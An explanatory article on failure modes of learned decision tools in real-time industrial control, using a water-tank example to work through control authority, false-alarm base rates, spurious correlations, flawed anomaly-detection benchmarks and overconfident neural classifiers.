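# Failure modes of AI decision tools in real-time control: false patterns, conflicting commands and fail-safe design

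## How a learned tool fits into a control loop

Control engineers keep physical processes near a target value, such as a set water level in a tank or a power grid frequency of 50 or 60 hertz. For most of the field's history, their equipment followed rules written by people. Operators of grids, waterworks, factories and vehicles now also use software based on models fitted to data. Such software is a learned tool if its output informs or sets a control action. It may forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, detect a failing pump from its sensor record, or choose a pump's speed.

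Equipment acts on whatever command arrives, so an error in a learned tool can have physical effects. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies warn of process models that drift over time and of bypassed safety processes. They use "operational technology" to mean programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world.

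### The feedback loop

The example here is a tank that supplies a town with water. It has a floor area of 10 m² and overflows when the water is 10 m deep. The town draws 0.2 m³ of water per second. A fill pump can deliver anything from 0 to 0.5 m³/s, and a drain valve can release up to 0.3 m³/s. One sensor measures the water level, and a controller reads it every 10 seconds and sends new commands. A real town with this demand would have a far larger tank, but a small one keeps the arithmetic simple and the time available to respond short.

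The tank and its water are the process. The pump and the valve are actuators, devices that act on the process. The controller compares the measured level with a setpoint, the target value, and computes a command from the difference. The actuator carries out the command, the level changes, and the next reading returns the result to the controller. This feedback lets the controller correct for disturbances that nobody measures. If a pipe leaks, for example, the level falls and the controller speeds up the pump, even though no sensor has detected the leak.

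How fast the level moves follows from the flows:

rate of change of level = (pump flow − town's draw − drain flow) ÷ floor area

With the pump at full power and the drain shut, the level rises at (0.5 − 0.2 − 0) ÷ 10 = 0.03 m/s, or 0.3 m between decisions. At that rate, a half-full tank overflows after about 167 seconds. With the pump off and the drain shut, the level falls at 0.02 m/s and the same tank is empty in 250 seconds. A fully open drain exactly offsets a pump at full power.

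A conventional controller for this tank needs only one rule. The pump delivers 0.2 m³/s, which covers the town, plus 0.1 m³/s for every metre the level is below the setpoint. If the setpoint is 5 m and the level is 4 m, the pump delivers 0.3 m³/s and the level rises at 0.01 m/s, reaching 4.1 m by the next decision. Each decision closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the level settles at 5 m without overshooting.

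If the same rule runs once every 250 seconds, the first command, correct when the controller issued it, stays in force far too long and raises the tank level from 4 m to 6.5 m. The next command lowers it to 2.75 m, and the one after that raises it to about 8.4 m. Every control loop therefore has a time limit for measuring, computing and acting, and a good answer that comes too late can be a bad command. The limit is 10 seconds for the tank and a fraction of a second for a relay that has to clear a short circuit on a power line.

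Learned tools may not meet these limits. CISA and its partners note that the requirements differ greatly between sectors and matter more when the tool takes an active part in control. They also note that running supervisory software in the cloud can add delay. A large model that needs 30 seconds to answer could still advise the tank's operator on tonight's pumping, but it could not run the 10-second loop.

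### The layers of a plant

Most plants contain many such loops, and engineers commonly use the Purdue model to group the equipment around them into levels. Level 0 holds the field devices, which for the tank are the level sensor, the pump and the valve. Level 1 holds the local controllers, typically small rugged computers called programmable logic controllers. One of these runs the tank's 10-second loop. At level 2, an operator watches the process on a screen and can change setpoints. Level 3 covers the whole site, including the archive of past measurements and maintenance planning. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's office networks, used for business tasks such as buying electricity for the pump.

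A protection system is separate from this ladder of normal control. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to prevent a hazard. For the tank, it could be a float switch near the rim that cuts the pump's power regardless of what the controller commands. The tank as described has no such switch, so only its normal control prevents a pump at full power from flooding the site.

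A learned tool can sit at any of these levels, including the protection layer. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection and Control*, from the engineering society IEEE's committee on protective relays (PSRC), lists neural-network fault detection among the emerging applications. The targets are high-impedance faults, such as a broken line lying on dry ground, which draw so little current that ordinary relays may miss them. There is a good case for a learned detector here, but it brings statistical judgement into the layer engineers rely on when their other judgements have failed.

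### Three degrees of authority

A tool's authority is a better guide to its danger than the level at which it operates. An advisory tool gives a person a forecast, an alarm or a recommendation. A target-setting tool sends a setpoint to a conventional controller, which drives the actuator. A direct tool drives the actuator itself. The same model can serve in all three roles, because the roles differ in where the model's output goes.

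An operator can catch an advisory tool's mistake given enough time and some evidence from another source. In the tank example, an operator who follows a mistaken recommendation to pump at full power has under three minutes to notice. The need for evidence is harder to meet, since an operator who sees only the tool's summary has no grounds for rejecting it. CISA and its partners add that false alarms distract operators, and that people who rely on a tool can lose the skill of running the plant by hand. If an operator accepts every recommendation, the tool is in effect controlling the plant directly, even if its documentation calls it advisory.

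A target-setting tool leaves in place a conventional controller whose rule engineers have analysed and tested. Noise in the model's output will not make the pump lurch from one speed to another, and a simple check can reject any target outside an agreed range. Without that check, the controller will follow a bad target as closely as a good one. If the learned tool sends a setpoint of 11 m to the one-line controller above, a half-full tank overflows in a little over 200 seconds, about forty seconds later than the 167 it would take with the pump at full power throughout.

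When the tool has direct authority, its output sets the pump's flow, and an error takes effect within the same cycle. CISA and its partners advise caution with active systems for this reason, since trouble can escalate before operators know of it. The learned tool has no safeguards of its own, so an error can be caught only by those that engineers have added between the tool and the equipment, or beside it: limits on the command, a simpler controller that can take over, an interlock (a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action when a physical condition is met), or a separate protection system.

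Engineers still give learned tools direct authority because of their performance. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US scientific academies, describes a racing drone whose controller had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It outperformed earlier controllers built on control theory and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the track slightly, human champions easily outflew it because what it had learned did not carry over. The equivalent change in a plant, such as a replacement pump or a pipe slowly silting up, may be harder to notice than an altered race track, and the tool will go on issuing commands.

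### Where learned tools are in use

CISA and its partners sort examples of use by Purdue level. In the table below, the last column is an inference from their descriptions.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of learned tools | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Devices supply data for training and for spotting deviations | None |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminals | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | Advisory or direct |
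| 2, local supervision | Control-room screens, supervisory systems | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator | Advisory |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Advisory |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents for workflows, combined analysis of plant and office data | None over equipment |

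The agencies describe established and potential uses together and give no counts, so the table shows where learned tools fit but not how many are running. It also shows that much of the field is advisory, with a model right beside the actuator only at level 1.

Grid operators report the same. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two learned forecasting tools it has built, one for the charge held in the grid's batteries and one for the demand of large flexible consumers. Each forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, a day ahead and a week ahead, and updates every hour. The main forecast is the average of seven models, and a neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT also lists a detector of faulty market prices as a current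 use, though the detector is still in development. The fixed rules now used to find these faults have missed some for more than six months. ERCOT lists real-time optimisation of power flows only as a possible use, where learning might speed up a slow calculation. It calls its adoption slow, in part because engineers find the models hard to interpret and explain.

PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, reached a similar judgement a year earlier. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says AI has enormous potential that will take time to realise.

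A working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, surveyed 109 people from 26 countries, including 58 system operators, between late 2022 and early 2023 for its technical brochure *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. The group asked where organisations were using or considering machine-learning tools, so the answers don't measure deployment, and they are now more than three years old. Drawing also on a literature review, the group picked five use cases for their maturity and interest: forecasting renewable energy, checking whether the grid would survive a sudden loss, managing alarms, visual inspection, and relieving congested lines. All five fit into a human operator's working day.

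More recent surveys come from consultancies. L.E.K.'s *AI Breaks Out* (2026), drawing on the firm's 2025 study of energy companies, finds that limited trials have given way to broader but uneven deployment in operations, with poor data a common obstacle. Operations here includes cost and system planning as well as reliability. Verdantix's *Market Insight* on grid operations more helpfully separates uses by how much authority the tool has. It finds that adoption is accelerating in forecasting, planning and asset monitoring but remains limited in autonomous real-time control. The finding of limited use in control deserves some weight because consultancies have an interest in describing a growing market. Some industries have gone further than the grid, for example in cooling data centres.

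Advice to operators is becoming more specific. In a March 2026 webinar, EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, presented a test application that lets operators ask about grid alarms in plain English. It sorts the alarms by urgency and, since this year's update, suggests basic actions. The application uses a large language model. CISA and its partners place such models mainly on business networks, but this one directly assists grid operators. EPRI keeps operational data separate from the model and claims that built-in guardrails eliminate invented answers. That is a developer's claim about a demonstration, and it is in tension with the agencies' view that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. ERCOT foresees language models recommending emergency measures such as load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the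 grid. A person would still give the command but would have very little time to question the recommendation.

### Three tools on one tank

Suppose the owner of the water tank buys three learned tools. A fault detector compares the commands sent to the pump with how the water level responds, and alerts the operator when the pump seems to be failing. A filling tool runs the pump to fill the tank when electricity is cheap. A flow tool adjusts the drain valve so that outflow matches inflow, which keeps the water level, and therefore the pressure in the town's pipes, steady.

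Each of the three tools is useful and may have passed its tests when it ran alone. On the tank, they share one process and depend on the same level sensor, so a single bad reading reaches the operator, the pump and the valve within 10 seconds. This raises the questions of whether a fault reported by the detector is real, whether the filling tool and the flow tool send commands that agree, and what stops a bad command before the water reaches the rim.

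## How a detector finds patterns that are not there

When the tank's fault detector reports a failing pump, the operator has to decide whether to believe it. Such a detector commonly uses a model fitted to records of a healthy pump and raises an alarm if the measured change in level differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold. Ripples on the surface, electrical noise in the sensor and small swings in the town's demand also cause differences. Occasionally one of these differences exceeds the threshold while the pump is sound, causing a false alarm.

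### The share of alarms that are real

How far the operator should trust an alarm depends on three quantities. The sensitivity is the probability that a fault triggers an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a decision made without a fault triggers one anyway. The base rate is how often faults really occur, here as a fraction of decisions. Bayes' theorem combines them:

real alarms per decision = sensitivity × base rate

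false alarms per decision = false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

share of alarms that are real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

Suppose the tank's detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision, and the pump develops one fault in 100 days. The detector makes 8,640 decisions a day, or 864,000 in 100 days. If each fault counts once, at the first decision it affects, the base rate is 1 in 864,000. Over the 100 days, the operator can expect 864 false alarms, or 8.64 a day, and 0.99 real ones, so about one alarm in 870 is real.

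The detector is nevertheless right in 99.9% of its decisions. A detector that never raised an alarm would do better, with one mistake in 864,000, so accuracy is a useless measure when faults are rare. The same problem arises in training. Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020), in *Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant*, used a simulated reactor to train a model to predict which of about 750 alarms should be on. Nearly all of the alarms are off nearly all the time, so a model that always predicted "off" would look accurate. The researchers trained the model with an error measure that they expected to penalise this more heavily.

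The table shows what happens to the tank's operator when one of the numbers changes and the rest stay as they were.

| Case | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 8.64 | 1 in 870 |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 8.64 | 1 in 865 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 0.86 | 1 in 88 |
| One fault every 10 days | 8.64 | 1 in 88 |
| One decision an hour | 0.02 | 1 in 3.4 |

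Detecting every fault would change almost nothing, because the problem is false alarms rather than missed faults. Deciding only once an hour helps most, but the tank can overflow long before the next decision.

The other remedy is a higher threshold. Suppose that, with a healthy pump, the difference between predicted and measured change follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A threshold of 3.3 cm in either direction then gives the false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A fault that reduces the pump's flow by 0.056 m³/s shifts the difference by 5.6 cm in 10 seconds, and the detector catches it 99% of the time. For half the alarms to be real, the threshold has to rise to about 4.9 cm, and the detector then catches the same fault at its first reading only about 76% of the time. It misses smaller faults more often. Real sensor noise also tends to produce more extreme values than a bell curve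 predicts, so the actual loss of sensitivity is probably larger.

CISA and its partner agencies touch on this trade-off in a fictional business case for predicting generator failures. The case requires erroneous alarms to be "rare" and to come with enough context for operators to act on them. It sets numerical targets for downtime, maintenance costs and equipment effectiveness, but no numerical limit on erroneous alarms. A buyer who can estimate how often the equipment fails can use the formula to calculate one.

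### Waiting for several alarms in a row

An obvious defence is to alert the operator only after three alarms in a row. If successive decisions were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. At 8,640 decisions a day, the operator would get a false alert about once in 300 years.

Successive decisions are rarely independent. Whatever caused one false alarm, such as a gust rippling the water or an air bubble on the sensor, is often still there 10 seconds later. Averaging can make the decisions even more dependent. If the detector averages the last minute of readings, two consecutive decisions share five of their six readings, and one wild value can influence six decisions in a row.

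Now let each false alarm have a 50% chance of being followed by another, and keep the overall rate at 8.64 a day. False alarms then come in runs with an average length of two, so there are 4.32 runs a day. Half of the runs reach a second alarm and a quarter reach a third:

4.32 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.08 false runs of three or more per day

The rule has cut the operator's interruptions by a factor of eight, whereas the independent calculation gave a factor of a million. About one alert in 110 is real. The operator also learns of every real fault 20 seconds later than before, and in that time a pump stuck at full power raises the level by 0.6 m.

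Each further consecutive alarm that the rule requires only halves the number of false runs, so it takes ten in a row to bring them down to about one in 100 days. Waiting for ten takes 90 seconds, more than half the time a half-full tank has before it overflows. This also assumes that the chance of another false alarm stays at 50% throughout the run. If the cause is a permanent shift in the sensor, the run continues until someone repairs the sensor, and no waiting rule will filter it out. A second instrument with different weaknesses, such as a meter on the pump's power supply, provides better confirmation than another reading from the first.

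### Searching many signals at once

A real plant has many sensors. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested detectors on an experimental loop of hot liquid sodium with 143 measurement and command channels. If a detector checked each channel separately, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per channel and independent noise, the chance of at least one false alarm at any decision would be 1 − 0.999¹⁴³, or about 13%. At the tank's pace, about 1,150 decisions a day would include a false alarm.

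The usual fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 143 channels it restores the overall rate to 0.1%, but raises each channel's threshold from 3.3 to about 4.5 standard deviations. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same trade-off for drift detectors, which raise an alarm when recent data no longer resemble a model's training data. In 30 days of repeated testing, one widely used measure, the population stability index, gave false alarms on nearly every day when each batch held fewer than 200 samples. The Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms in the three other detectors to which the study applied it, but also made them less sensitive. One detector with few false alarms had almost no sensitivity, so a low false-alarm count alone does not show that a detector works well.

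The number of tests grows even faster when software searches for relationships between signals. There are 10,153 pairs among 143 channels. Even if no two channels were related, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would flag about 500 pairs as related.

### Correlations between drifting series

That figure of 500 still assumes that each reading is independent of earlier readings on the same channel. But most plant signals drift, because water warms over a season, bearings wear and filters clog. Two quantities that drift at the same time will look related whether or not they are.

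George Udny Yule described the problem in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). In one of his examples, the share of English and Welsh marriages that took place in the Church of England fell between 1866 and 1911, and so did the death rate. Their correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed economists the same problem in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974). They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, and applied the standard test for a relationship. The test indicated a relationship in roughly three-quarters of the pairs, compared with the 5% expected from a valid test at the same significance level.

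The standard test fails because it treats every reading as new evidence. With n independent readings, the correlation between two unrelated signals scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For a day of tank readings that is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.3 would look overwhelming. Suppose instead that each signal keeps a fraction φ of its departure from average from one reading to the next. A standard approximation then replaces n with a smaller effective number:

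effective number of readings = n × (1 − φ²) ÷ (1 + φ²)

If φ is 0.999, a day's 8,640 readings carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and correlations of 0.3 in either direction commonly arise by chance. Reading the sensor every second would not help, because it would only record the same slow drift in finer detail. As φ approaches 1, the signal becomes a random walk and the approximation breaks down.

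A detector trained on such data can mistake a coincidence for a physical relationship. If the tank's water warmed during the same weeks in which the pump wore out, the detector may treat warm water as a sign of wear. Statisticians often work with changes between readings instead of the readings themselves, which removes most shared drift. But a slow drift may be the fault that the operator needs to know about. One of Blakely's detectors judged channels only by how fast and how erratically they were changing. On the real plant, it did no better than chance when a disturbance shifted readings by a constant amount. It did worse than chance when a disturbance froze sensors at a fixed value, because a frozen sensor varies less than a healthy one. Detectors that compared levels found the frozen sensors easily. A detector that works on changes therefore needs to be paired with one that works on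 levels.

### Real patterns that are not the fault

Some false alarms come from a real, repeatable pattern rather than noise, but the pattern belongs to something other than the fault. Machine-learning researchers call this a learned shortcut. Suppose every pump failure in the tank's records happened in August, when the town also draws more water. A detector trained on those records could do well on them by recognising August's high demand. It would then raise alarms in the first hot week of the following June and miss a pump failure in January. A change of sensor or a night shift that logs faults differently can also become a shortcut.

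An ordinary test will not reveal the problem if its data come from the same August as the training data. Engineers have to hold back data from a whole season, pump or site and test on that. Blakely points to a related problem, in which a detector trained only on a plant's most common mode of operation flags the rarer modes as anomalies. It will then seem to detect any test disturbance that occurs in a rare mode. To avoid this, he trained his detectors on every mode in the record, accepting a less sharply defined picture of normal operation.

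Langstrand and colleagues ran into the rare-mode problem with a model meant to hide the alarms that operators should expect during a planned procedure, so that unexpected ones would stand out. The model had learned from only 20 simulator runs. During a normal shutdown of the simulated reactor, it handled the early stages well, but as the crew cooled the reactor down, nine more expected alarms came in and it marked six of them as unexpected. It was more useful in a simulated coolant leak, where it cut a list of 105 alarms to 36 that pointed towards the cause. However, a plant spends far more time on routine operations, such as the shutdown in which the model was misleading, than on emergencies.

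Taking a majority vote of several models doesn't remove this kind of error. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) compared the alarms of a pool of models on data from a nuclear plant and found that many of them shared the same false positives. Two of the shared dates coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns. A third followed a high river flow and a very high tide, which tend to clog a plant's water intake, and the study suggests that staff may have acted in time to prevent an emergency stop. It concludes that agreement between models is a reliable sign of a physical event. That seems fair, but a scheduled shutdown is also a physical event, and the operator already knew about it. Models trained on the same records have the same gaps, so their alarms are not independent evidence of a fault.

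*From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes TAMIS, a deployed tool that monitors electricity production. Before its introduction, the main difficulty was the number of alarms. TAMIS ranks deviations and sends experts a daily report of the most critical ones, which they found easier to work through. Most of the remaining false positives came from out-of-distribution events, meaning conditions unlike those in the training data. Ranking suits a daily report but would be little use for a tank that can overflow within minutes.

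### Scores that random guessing can earn

A buyer might expect published test scores to expose detectors with these weaknesses. For years the most common scoring rule did the opposite. Researchers usually score a detector by its F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that are truly anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

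Many evaluations of anomaly detectors applied a rule called point adjustment before computing F1. If a detector flags any reading within an anomalous stretch, the rule credits it with the whole stretch, because one alert may be enough for an operator to act on. But the effect on the score is large. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 for the same set of predictions.

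Point adjustment can give a high score even to a detector that ignores the sensor and flags 5% of readings at random. Suppose the tank's sensor takes 1,000 readings in a little under three hours, and the pump is faulty for one stretch of 100. The detector will flag about five faulty readings and 45 sound ones, which gives a precision of 0.1, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.07. The chance that at least one flag falls in the faulty stretch is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If one does, point adjustment counts all 100 faulty readings as detected but leaves the number of false flags at 45, so F1 rises to 0.82. At the same setting, the detector would give the tank's operator an average of 432 false alarms on each day without a fault.

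*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that, with point adjustment, random scores can rival the best published methods on the field's own benchmarks. On five datasets, random scores earned an F1 between 0.80 and 0.97 with point adjustment and between 0.08 and 0.23 without it. This casts doubt on any claim of progress based on point-adjusted scores, but it does not show that the methods themselves were worthless.

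Researchers have since proposed many replacement measures. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) classifies measures by their resistance to random scoring, judging mainly from their design. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this resistance by giving random scores to twelve measures. He mainly used 250 series, each with one anomaly that typically covers about 0.3% of the readings, and counted how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors. The replacements resisted random scoring when the random detector had a single attempt. It succeeded on at most 11% of the series under the most lenient measure, affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms near an anomaly.

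Random guessing looked more competitive under some measures when Lyu allowed several attempts and kept only the best, much as a researcher might rerun a model with different random starting values and publish the highest score. Under affiliation F1, it looked competitive on a quarter of the series with three attempts and on 98% with 41. Under measures based on the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against false-alarm rate, it needed nine to eleven attempts to look competitive on a quarter of the series. Results under measures based on precision and recall barely changed, except on one of the five additional benchmarks.

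Base rates explain the difference. A random alarm is correct only as often as anomalies occur, so when anomalies make up 0.3% of the data, a random detector's average precision stays near 0.3% however many times someone reruns it. An ROC score doesn't depend on the base rate, and with only one anomaly in a series, a lucky ranking can push it far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Keeping the best of many runs is the same error as searching many signals and reporting the one that triggered. Lyu's work is a single-author preprint, and his six comparison detectors are fairly simple. Their simplicity makes the 90% mark easier to reach but has less effect on the comparison between kinds of measure.

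Another repair is to subtract what chance would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) considers a family of scores, known as VUS, that allow some tolerance in time around each anomaly. Widening the tolerance can raise the score without any better detection. The paper applies a correction long used for comparing clusterings:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) ÷ (perfect score − expected random score)

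In Lyu's tests, a typical random attempt scored 0.60 on the ROC version of VUS. If that is the expected random score, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.50 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

A measure may not suit a control room even if random guessing scores poorly on it. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proposes a strict measure, LARM, on the assumption that staff might switch off a detector after its first false alarm and so miss its later detections. In one comparison, the method with the highest F1 ranked clearly lower under LARM. A more tolerant version, ALARM, allows some false alarms and penalises a method that detects nothing. The right ranking for a buyer depends on how the operators would actually respond to false alarms.

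### False alarms per day on real plants

Even with better measures, results depend on where the test data came from. Much of the evidence on industrial detectors comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant. *NoBOOM*, which presents labelled data from real chemical processes, including a running plant at the chemical company BASF, argues that simulated data are generally not a sufficient replacement. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, compared detectors on data from real pilot-scale distillation. By Blakely's account, they tested thirty methods on the simulation and two pilot plants, and average scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulation. No method was consistently the best. The comparison used F1 and a precision-recall score, so an operator cannot tell from it how many false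 alarms to expect in a day.

Blakely fixed the false-alarm rate in his study before looking at any results. His detectors received a reading every 30 seconds, which makes 2,880 decisions a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore allows about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% about 29. The limit applies per decision, so a detector that decides less often raises fewer false alarms. One of his neural networks gave roughly one score for every 20 readings, so a rate of 0.1% allows it about one false alarm a week.

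He trained eleven detectors on normal records from the Tennessee Eastman simulation and from the sodium loop. He then altered both sets of records in the same ways to imitate attacks on sensors and controls. The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector in each of two families flagged, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the second of four severity levels. The classical family consists of older statistical methods and other relatively simple detectors.

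| Disturbance | Classical, simulation | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulation | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Imitated operator actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Shift consistent with physics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Decaying sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
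| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The neural detectors lost most of their performance on the real plant, while the classical ones kept theirs except on the oscillating flow. A detector that flags only a tenth of the altered readings may still alert someone to the disturbance. But a buyer who chose a neural detector for its simulation results would have been badly misled about how often it would respond on this plant. None of the detectors caught the replayed readings, which had been normal when the plant first produced them.

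Blakely warns against concluding that older methods are better in general. More than 96% of the segments in the plant's record were steady running, and the record contained no startups or shutdowns. He expects learned models to outperform older methods where a process keeps changing, but he could not test that with his data. The two processes also differ in other ways besides one being simulated, so the study can't establish what caused the drop.

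He also tried a plain limit alarm, which triggers when a sensor leaves its permitted range. It produced no false alarms, but it detected essentially nothing at the severity shown in the table, and even at the highest level its median detection rate was 0.109. A plant can avoid false alarms this way if it accepts that most disturbances will go undetected until they are large.

A control room may be able to handle three false alarms a day, but on a plant with one real fault in 100 days, false alarms would outnumber real ones by nearly 300 to one. The figure of three is uncertain because Blakely set each detector's threshold using that detector's training data. Models usually fit their training data more closely than new data, so the false alarm rate in operation is likely to be higher, though a trial on new records could show otherwise.

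## Why a model can be confident about meaningless input

Some learned tools not only raise an alarm but also name the fault and give a probability. Suppose the tank's fault detector includes a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list, in this case "sound pump", "worn pump" and "blocked inlet". The level sensor's cable works loose, the reading drops to 0 m, and the operator's screen shows "worn pump, 99.9%". The classifier is working as designed, even though the reading contains no information about the pump.

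### From scores to a stated probability

A neural-network classifier first computes a number, called a score, for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of a class = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

If the three scores are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. If the scores are −97, −99 and −100, the probabilities are the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Three very low scores might have indicated that the input resembles none of the classes, but softmax discards that information.

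The 84% therefore means only that the first class is the most likely if the input belongs to one of the three. None of the classes covers a loose cable, so the calculation divides the full 100% among three descriptions of a pump.

### Confidence far from the training data

A network has low confidence when it gives every class a similar score, but a strange input does not reliably produce similar scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

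A ReLU network consists of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Because each unit is linear on either side of zero, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output score is a linear function of the input.

The proof follows a straight line outward from the point where every input is zero. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one score eventually exceeds all the others by a gap that grows without limit.

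With two classes and a gap of 0.5t at distance t, the confidence is:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5t))

This gives 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. The confidence rises only because the classifier extends a straight line, not because there is more evidence at t = 20 than at t = 2.

The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear up to its final scores, which covers most standard layers used with ReLU units. It also requires that no two classes have scores that respond identically to every input within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Finally, the inputs must be able to grow without limit, a condition that real sensors don't meet because their range is bounded.

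A sensor's bounded range offers only limited protection, because readings within it can still be far from the training average. Engineers usually rescale inputs so that this average becomes zero and one standard deviation becomes one unit. Suppose the tank's level averaged 5 m in the training records, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A reading of 0 m is within the sensor's range but 25 units from the average, where the formula above gives a confidence of 99.9996%. If software rejects any reading outside 4 to 6 m, the distance cannot exceed 5 units and the confidence cannot exceed 92%. But this check treats each input separately, so it would accept full pump power together with a steady level. Each reading is ordinary, but the combination is physically impossible on this tank unless the drain is open.

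Hein and colleagues tested image classifiers on noise with a limited input range. They scaled up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident, then forced every pixel back into the valid brightness range. Normally trained classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images, depending on the dataset. The team then trained classifiers to spread their confidence evenly over all classes when shown noise, which cut the share to about half on one dataset and to under 4% on the other three. These results are old and concern images rather than equipment such as pumps, but they show that limiting the input range does not by itself prevent a model from being confident about meaningless input.

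In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each score depends on how close the input is to stored examples and fades with distance, so Hein and colleagues could prove that the class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values separately for each input, keeps the scores bounded, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 100%. It can still be far too high, since a gap of 10 between two scores gives 99.995%.

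### Calibration, recognition and correctness

Calibration, detection of out-of-distribution inputs and correctness are separate matters, though people often treat a confidence figure as if it settled all three. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. Engineers can check this on records held back from training. Detecting an out-of-distribution input means identifying it as unlike the training data. Correctness concerns a single answer. A well-calibrated model is still wrong one time in ten at 90% confidence, and a model can be right about an unfamiliar input by luck.

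The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. It works on familiar inputs, but inputs far enough from the data still get high confidence. If the constant is 5, the two-class example reaches 99.3% confidence at a distance of 50 instead of 10.

Different sensor faults on the tank expose the difference:

- A spiking sensor jumps from 5 m to 10 m for a single reading. The input is far outside the training data, and the classifier may give its highest confidence of the day. A recognition check, even a simple range limit, would catch it.
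- A stuck sensor goes on reporting 5 m while the pump fills the tank. Each reading is among the most ordinary in the records, so a check on single readings finds nothing unusual. The answer "sound pump, level steady" is confident, familiar and wrong.
- A miscalibrated sensor registers a rise of 10 cm as 9 cm. A sound pump now looks slightly weak, and the classifier's probability of wear is too high every time. The inputs still look familiar, but of the warnings given at 90%, perhaps only 60% are now right.

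Replacing a part can easily introduce the last fault. The National Academies report an equivalent problem in medicine, where models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on data from other machines.

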